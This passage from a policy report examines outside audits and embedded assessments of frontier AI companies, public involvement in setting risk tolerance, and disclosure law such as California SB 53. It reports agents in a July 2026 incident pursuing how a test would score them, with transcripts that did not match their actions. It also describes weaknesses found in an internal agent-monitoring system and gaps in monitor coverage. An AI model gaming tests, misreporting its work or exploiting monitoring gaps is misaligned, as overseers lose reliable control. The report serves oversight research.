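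Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly vouch for a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 is more demanding still, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They concede that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

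The scale is useful because the phrase "independently assessed" does not tell a reader how much the assessor relied on the developer's word. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it took OpenAI's answers on trust. An auditor at AAL-2 would have to rely less on such answers, and one at AAL-4 could rule out that OpenAI was lying about anything important.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw any conclusion whose assumptions no longer hold. They propose periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after important changes, and automated checks for whatever changes fastest.

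Most of their other proposals concern the auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Governments could require audits when they buy AI systems. A company that failed an audit could then lose a contract, which would be a consequence in Bovens's sense even without a regulator.

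Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, and these organisations could gain work and influence if companies adopted it. That is a reason to scrutinise the details, although the plan would also impose new restrictions on auditors. A harder problem is that auditors need a standard to audit against. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules, but AI developers and assessors still disagree about basic matters such as how much access a test requires. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

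### The first embedded assessments

Embedded assessments address the access problem, usually by bringing assessors into the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues argue that this can be safer for the company as well as more informative for the assessor, because sensitive material stays on the company's devices instead of being sent over the internet to someone else's.

METR carried out the first such exercise at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, to find weaknesses before an agent could exploit them. The employee found several that Anthropic had not known about, affecting how much activity the monitors covered and how reliably they recognised bad behaviour. METR considered some of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure,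 so an assessor working through an ordinary outside connection would probably have missed them. Anthropic fixed one weakness within 24 hours. METR published an account of the exercise that month and used the findings in its Frontier Risk Report in May.

One person could not cover much in three weeks. METR examined only some of the monitoring systems, and its account does not mention any assessment of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. The exercise was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be most willing to invite assessors when they expect a favourable result, although Anthropic got an unfavourable one in this case.

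The next embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries from a message board. They estimated that the transcripts left out about 10 per cent of the agents' activity. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed contained records that did not match what the agents had done. The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. No small team could read all the transcripts and entries in six days, so they delegated much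 of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The computing for this cost roughly $400,000.

In their August report, METR and Redwood identified the agents' drive to understand how the test would score them as one of the main motives. Outsiders could hardly have found this without the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. But the report explains how much the redactions mattered and where the investigators lacked access, so readers can at least judge how far to rely on it.

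The incident also shows why a company's own figures may not be enough to establish whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic from its internal coding agents. The relevant monitors did not cover the tests that led to the break-in. The figure may well have been accurate, but a small gap can matter a great deal if it includes the most dangerous work. An assessor inside the company can ask what the missed traffic consists of.

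In these assessments, METR and Redwood looked at particular safeguards and at the agents' behaviour. They did not set out to check whether the companies followed their safety frameworks. Charnock and colleagues list that check among the possible future uses of embedded assessments, because assessors inside a company could watch how people make decisions and see whether this matches the written policy.

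### What the chief executives promised, and what followed

In the September 2026 essay that committed Anthropic to embedded assessments, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company continuously host a team of outside assessors. The team's role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments", reporting incidents, and helping to assess how companies train their models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The assessors would get desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Sam Altman followed with a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a looser promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

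On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's incident, but had not given AISI its latest model.

Anthropic acted on the promise within about five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people. By early December, METR had published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. METR had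 earlier found Anthropic's February report unconvincing on a closely related subject.

OpenAI moved later and more cautiously. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares the main embedded assessments so far.

| Company and assessor | Start | Scale | Subject |
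|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: METR** | March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| **OpenAI: METR and Redwood** | Summer 2026 | Six days on site | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident |
| **Anthropic: METR** | October 2026 | Six people, with continuing access promised | Risk assessments |
| **OpenAI: Apollo** | Announced November 2026 | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
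| **OpenAI: Transluce** | Announced November 2026 | Six weeks on site | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| **OpenAI: METR** | Announced November 2026 | Two assessments intended | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an unusually broad pilot that asks four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Assessing those tests is closer to judging whether OpenAI's safety practices are adequate than running another test on a model would be.

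Critics argued that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman had promised. OpenAI gives assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the work, but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

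The criticism seems a fair reading of the promise. An assessor with access to selected checkpoints has to ask before following a suspicion into a neighbouring project, which an employee can do without asking. The pilots are still a large improvement on giving assessors a few days with a model before its release. Goodfire's role is the least like outside scrutiny because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work.

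Gyges makes the more basic objection that METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. This objection applies even if Anthropic grants all the access it promised. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

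METR's unfavourable review in May is evidence that these ties have not made it docile. The concern about METR's authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. METR could publicise its removal, and the embarrassment might deter Anthropic from doing so.

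### Duration, publication, redaction and escalation

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with extra investigations after serious incidents. A fixed-period assessment is easier to plan, but it can end just as the assessors find something interesting, and the company's systems may change soon after they leave. American regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and maintain a continuous presence at the largest banks. However, assessors who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt their views. Rotating the assessors would help, but few people are qualified to do the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest instead that other members of the assessors' organization, who work elsewhere, could review the findings.

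Unannounced visits would give the company no chance to prepare. They are standard in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards inspections, but are harder to arrange where visitors need vetting and special equipment.

Publication can range from nothing at all to a detailed report with evidence. Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least every three months, after which the company would explain which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the others. A statement saying only that an assessment took place would have the same fault as the minimalist compliance review. Some companies may want a clause that lets them block publication of the findings. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but the public would then see good results more often than bad ones.

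Companies can reasonably redact some information. Amodei would allow redactions to protect security, legal privilege, commercially sensitive information and other people's confidences, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Companies could stretch the commercial category, because news that their safeguards do not work is nearly always commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have assessors state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Apollo has secured a similar right at OpenAI, along with the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

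Another of OpenAI's terms could matter more for checks on adherence. Apollo, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against errors and gossip. However, employees may be the only people who know that a team skipped a required step, and one of the main arguments for compliance reviews is that employees may tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers. Without other proof, Apollo could publish such an account only if OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, which would at least alert readers to a gap.

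Publication may be too slow if assessors find an urgent problem. METR's report on the March pilot describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic refused to fix. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors first go to a senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. In exceptional cases, where these bodies had failed to act, assessors would report to a government body.

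Assessors' findings would have the most force if assessors reported them to a government, which may be able to investigate or order changes. Such reporting is also the step most likely to deter companies from inviting assessors in, and where no law requires an assessment, companies can refuse. Illinois has removed part of that choice by requiring large developers to commission a yearly compliance audit, which a later section covers.

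## The part played by academics, civil society and the public

Commitment VIII also covers academics, civil society and the public, most of whom are not professional testers of AI models. Their involvement is usually brief and hard to trace.

### Academics as testers

OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a "Red Teaming Network" of individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations, who look for dangers ranging from biological threats to social harms. According to OpenAI, external red-teamers tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 to see whether it could help somebody build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether it could replicate itself. But OpenAI describes the network only as a whole, so readers can't tell whether a particular university studied bioweapons or social bias.

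OpenAI also uses expert probing, in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and answer a survey, rather than attacking specific safeguards as red-teamers do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel that assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 using model versions that answer harmful requests. The panel worked through biological scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI included the exercise in its pre-release assessment and reported it in the system cards.

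These experts scored the model, but OpenAI decided what the scores meant for the release. People who advise on the design of a test have even less say in the outcome. When outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. That is a good way to treat advice, but reviewers who help improve a method do not necessarily endorse the results.

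OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors and says that payment never depends on what they find. METR and other testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from an unreleased model. However, one of OpenAI's contract excerpts lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from the public version. Under those terms, an academic who found something alarming before release and could not get OpenAI's consent would have to reproduce it on the public version before publishing.

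### Measuring what novices can do

Researchers can measure how much help a model gives novices, known as "uplift", rather than rely on experts' guesses. They give some novices the model and compare their performance with that of others who have only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a physical laboratory whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

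*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. According to Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift*, the company ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. The two studies got very different results:

| Test | Novices with AI | Novices with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory: completed the core sequence** | 5.2% | 6.6% |
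| **Laboratory: completed the cell culture task** | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| **Computer: overall accuracy** | Over 17% | About 5% |
| **Computer: score on a virology test** | 27.7% | 5.1% |

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks from the first row. Only nine people finished the core sequence, four of them with AI, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

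Still, the trial corrected an impression created by computer-based tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Answering such questions is evidently different from helping a beginner do laboratory work. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results were published in February 2026, by which time the companies had newer models. A study of this kind can check a company's general assumptions about risk, but it is too slow to inform most individual releases.

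The trial's funders, who included the Frontier Model Forum, commented on the design but had no authority over it, and an advisory board authorised publication. However, the trial's results could not show whether any model had crossed a company's danger threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices, and deciding whether a 1.4-fold improvement is meaningful requires a judgement about how much extra danger matters.

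### Access and legal protection for independent researchers

Academics who want to choose their own questions need access to models on terms that let them publish criticism. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and colleagues, calls company access programmes "an inadequate substitute" for independent access, because they represent few communities, have too little funding and are not independent of the company's interests. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a government body or a public-private partnership could instead run a research access scheme managed by a third party.

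Researchers can test a released model without joining a programme, but doing so may break the company's terms of service. A researcher who tries to get bomb-making advice from a chatbot looks much like a customer who wants to make a bomb. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. They propose that companies voluntarily promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour).

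The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith research, even if the findings embarrass them. In return, researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. A company might still worry that criminals would pose as researchers. These conditions only partly address that worry, since someone has to decide who acted in good faith, but the company would not have to remove any of its filters.

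More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting protections for third-party AI research. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections, including some from the US Department of Justice, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. AI researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against circumventing digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* noted that the next chance to change those rules was three years away. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to protect this research by law.

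Companies have adopted more of the security part of this agenda than the rest. OpenAI told the OECD that it has a vulnerability disclosure policy and a bug bounty programme that allow good-faith security researchers to red-team its systems. For unwanted model behaviour, it offers a feedback form, which does not protect people from losing their accounts if they publish the problems they find.

HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers, has since drawn up a standard promise for AI, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. The promise gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection, but only where a company adopts it.

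### Civil society: advisers and watchdogs

The frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI allow for civil society involvement but do not guarantee it. OpenAI, for example, "may solicit" input from experts "and other stakeholders". In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that expert feedback was helping it revise its *Preparedness Framework*, but it did not identify the experts.

OpenAI's advisory councils are easier to identify. Its Global Physician Network and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advise on mental health and users' well-being, which are not among the catastrophic risks in its safety framework. *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg report, covered a planned body closer to those risks, a "Frontier Risk Council" in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with OpenAI's teams. Its members would be security practitioners, who know a lot about attacks but do not represent the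 people an attack would harm.

Watchdogs such as the Future of Life Institute are more independent, partly because they don't need the companies' permission. Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, found that none of the twelve frameworks included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anyone can check this against the published text.

Watchdogs working from public documents can score the same company very differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, also gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent but gave Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because they counted written promises while other groups included research and system cards. None of these scores can establish what happens inside a company. Even Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which give critics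 much more to read, "still largely rely on self-reporting", according to GovAI.

Watchdogs hope that bad publicity will make companies improve. Stelling and colleagues write that research supports this, particularly where a company's reputation affects recruitment or its relations with regulators. The four works they cite are weak evidence. Two are about how responsible companies attract staff, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and one, presumably cited by mistake, is about contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren. The idea is plausible, but it needs better evidence from AI companies.

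### What companies have asked the public

Members of the public help to find dangerous flaws. They can earn bug bounties, and OpenAI has put its models on public "jailbreak arenas", where people compete to get past safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists user feedback as one way the company may learn of a safety incident. In each case, the company decides what to do with the information.

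Companies have also asked people about their values. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for how a chatbot should behave. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. The exercise was called Collective Constitutional AI.

OpenAI ran a larger international exercise in 2025 on its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.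 Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The exercise had an effect, but OpenAI controlled it throughout. It chose the requests, which it admits shaped the feedback, and did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It also warned that public input was less likely to change the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

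Neither exercise asked people how much catastrophic risk they would accept, or at what point a company should stop developing a model. OpenAI's 2025 update on its Seoul commitments lists its work on "democratic methods" under societal impact, separately from frontier risk.

No signatory appears to have reported involving the public in setting its tolerance for severe risk. This finding is based on version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* for Anthropic; the *Preparedness Framework*, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Seoul update, the OECD report and the account of the 2025 exercise for OpenAI; and the December 2025 comparisons by METR and by Stelling and colleagues for the other ten companies with frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company zero for seeking public input or outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate. The only exception they mention is Google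 DeepMind, which got 10 per cent for drawing on research and industry forums. The eight signatories without frameworks have published no tolerance for severe risk on which to consult.

### Should the public help to set acceptable risk?

The main argument for involving the public is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how much of it is acceptable. A pandemic that somebody started with an AI model's help would kill people who had never used the model or profited from it. Anderljung and colleagues argue more generally that decisions about such powerful models should not be left to their developers alone.

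The frameworks contain judgements that technical expertise cannot settle, such as what scale of harm to focus on. xAI's threshold for misuse refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company states what probability of such a disaster it would accept. Companies also have to weigh very different harms against each other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls methods for judging overall risk underdeveloped, partly because the risks range from cyber-attacks to the erosion of trust and violations of rights.

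Critics can reply that most people know too little about biology or computer security to judge these risks. This is a good reason to leave the tests to specialists, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts could estimate the danger, and a panel of citizens could then consider whether, say, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a given disaster was acceptable. The two tasks cannot be fully separated, because people's answers to such questions depend heavily on how someone explains the evidence. Experts' estimates can also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions of the laboratory trial with its outcome. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. A panel should therefore hear how uncertain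 the experts are, although this result is no evidence that the public would have guessed better.

Secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Anthropic, for example, may redact its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets or public safety. A panel could discuss how many deaths would be intolerable without seeing instructions for making a pathogen, but it would need to know roughly how likely those deaths were, and the evidence for that may be confidential. Outside reviewers with access to the full report could brief the panel, though its members would have to trust the reviewers.

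Companies can also object that consultation is too slow, because they release models every few weeks or months and a citizens' panel could not meet before each release. But a tolerance for risk should last much longer than a model. Anthropic changed its policy repeatedly in 2026, for example, but those changes need not have altered a public judgement about acceptable deaths.

It is harder to say which public should decide. OpenAI's thousand participants all had to read English, and no group of that size can speak for everyone a global disaster would affect. Elected governments have a better claim to represent their citizens, and they already set limits on risk in industries such as nuclear power. But most of the people at risk live outside the six countries where signatories are based. International panels could at least make those people's views known. If companies ran the panels, they would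 need to publish the panels' advice and explain why they rejected any of it, as OpenAI did with the technical advice on gpt-oss.

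## What companies disclose at each release, and what the law requires

Most people who want to know whether outsiders tested a model have to rely on the system card. A company can truthfully write in a card that external experts tested its model and still leave readers unable to judge what the testing was worth. To do that, they need eight pieces of information:

1. The assessor's name, so that they can look up its expertise and its ties to the company.
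2. The version tested, since a checkpoint may differ from the model that the public gets.
3. The dates, which show how long the assessor had and whether its findings could have influenced the release.
4. The access, such as whether the assessor could read the model's reasoning or question the company's staff.
5. Whether the safeguards were on or off.
6. The results, including those of tests that failed or proved nothing.
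7. The assessor's own account, and whether the company had to approve it.
8. The company's response, meaning what it changed or why it changed nothing.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives another list of what such assessments should disclose: the system tested, the tools and supporting software, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. This list is more precise than the one above about how an assessor ran the test, but it leaves out the assessor's identity, the dates, and who controlled the text. A company could disclose everything on it without revealing that the testers received the model only after the public did. The dates mattered a great deal in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

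### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and presented it as better than its rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety testing that day. Over the next five months, it gave out information in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed about safety testing |
|---|---|
| **25 March** | Nothing |
| **2–3 April** | It had tested the model internally before release, and a model card would follow |
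| **16 April** | A short model card that did not mention outside testers |
| **28 April** | A 17-page update that mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them |
| **April to June** | Further technical reports, which still did not name the testers |
| **29 August** | AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model, AISI only after its release |

Google said it had not published a card because the model was "experimental". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said in early April that Google used such limited releases to collect feedback and would publish a card when the model was ready for full launch. But the release was hard to call limited, because Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

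For *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google whether the British or American government institute had tested the model. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, but it did not answer the question in its statement. Nolan and Kahn concluded that this silence potentially violated Commitment VIII.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The update on 28 April gave much more information about Google's own tests, reporting that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but had not reached a dangerous level. Google disclosed that outside testing had taken place but gave no details about it.

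On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from a cross-party group of British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports counted 60 signatories, and the website now lists 63. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they accused the company of releasing the model "without the transparency required by paragraph VIII" of the Seoul commitments, and called this a breach of trust with governments and the public. They made three demands:

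- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever label it carries.
- Google should publish a timetable for its safety reports on all future models.
- For each release, Google should name the government agencies and independent testers involved and give the exact dates of their work.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that testing by AISI and other outsiders was "part of our development process", including for Gemini 2.5. TIME learned that Google had shared the model with AISI only after its release on 25 March. Without that detail, readers of the spokesperson's statement would probably assume that AISI had tested the model before release.

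Google was still developing the model and could have applied any findings from AISI to later versions, but AISI could not have influenced the decision to release the first version. The reported information also omits when the three other testers had the model, which version they used and what they found. Google's fullest disclosure therefore answered only the first question on the list above in any detail, and part of the third.

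Whether Google broke Commitment VIII depends on how strictly one reads it. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing for the letter, argues that Google "explicitly violated" it by not saying whether governments were involved, even when reporters asked. Google's best defence is that the commitment has no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for every model. On that reading, Google complied in August, 157 days after the release. But explaining only after two magazines enquired and parliamentarians wrote a letter is poor transparency, and the pledge would be nearly worthless if companies could always wait that long.

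The critics had a stronger case under the 2023 White House commitments, in which Google promised to publish a report on each significant new model. Nolan and Kahn thought those commitments almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. But giving AISI late access did not breach the Seoul commitments, which let companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate.

Other companies also published safety reports that were late or brief, or published none at all. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, 22 days after releasing the tool, the same delay as Google's. It chose not to publish one for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) judged Meta's card for Llama 4 to be about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joseph Miller,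 PauseAI UK's director, said the group had singled out Google because it was nearby, as Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its Summer 2026 index until 3 June. Its risk assessment grade covers what companies did with their current flagship models rather than what they promised. Three of the grade's six indicators cover outside involvement: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find vulnerabilities. The other three cover internal testing, so the grade is only a rough guide to outside involvement.

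The table sets the grades of four companies beside an example of how the public learned about outside testing of one of their models.

| Company | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra (2026): AISI published its method and results about two weeks after the launch |
| **Anthropic** | C+ | Claude Opus 5.5 (2026): METR published a summary of its pre-release test on the day of release |
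| **Google DeepMind** | C+ | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): Google named outside testers five months after the release |
| **Meta** | D+ | Llama 4 (2025): Meta published a short model card with little detail |

The examples show how much better informed the public is when assessors can publish for themselves. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly everything on the list is public, much of it in AISI's own report. That report came out after launch, so somebody deciding on launch day whether to trust the model would not have had it. The examples do not rank the companies' current practice, because the two weaker ones are more than a year older than the others.

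OpenAI came first for risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade. xAI got a D-, and Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got Fs. The institute also sent companies a survey with six questions on outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Z.ai's F suggests that cooperating with the index was not enough to earn a good grade.

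The reviewers were less impressed by outside checks on the companies themselves. They found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". They recommended that Google DeepMind introduce an independent audit and that Meta set up ways to audit its framework, and they credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

### California makes the explanation compulsory

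California was the first American state to enact a requirement similar to Commitment VIII. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Computing is simpler to measure than danger, but the law does not cover a company that builds an equally capable model with less computing.

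California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess how well its safeguards against them work. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It may put this information in a system card.

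Like the "if at all" in the Seoul pledge, this wording allows a developer to report no outside involvement. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, accordingly describes the duty as disclosing the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". The law does not define "extent". A court might expect more than Google's phrase about unnamed external testers, but the clause does not expressly require the testers' names, the dates, the version tested or the assessor's own report.

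The timing is much stricter than in the Seoul pledge. Developers must publish the information before or at release, so a card published 22 days later would break the law. Labelling the release "experimental" would probably not exempt it. The law does exempt giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can send an unreleased model to METR without publishing anything. A company could argue that a public trial is also evaluation, but that would be hard to defend if, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, hundreds of millions of people could use the model for any purpose.

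California's law also affects adherence, the third column of the grid. Large developers must "comply with" their own frameworks, so a company that promises outside testing without conditions and then skips it breaks the law. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless they did so reasonably and in good faith. Companies can still withdraw a promise to involve outsiders, but if they materially change a framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

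The state's attorney general enforces these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not provide for routine outside checks on compliance. Employees may be the most likely source of information about a breach, and the law protects those who report one to the attorney general. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The office gains information it did not have before but has no part in making the assessment, and the summaries are confidential.

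An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law that Newsom signed does not include this requirement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. The advocacy group cites a report on AI policy, commissioned by the governor, that used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can mislead the public despite the available evidence. The criticism is persuasive for adherence, because the attorney general cannot easily prosecute a breach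 that nobody outside the company can see. It applies less to a missing or late report, which anyone can notice.

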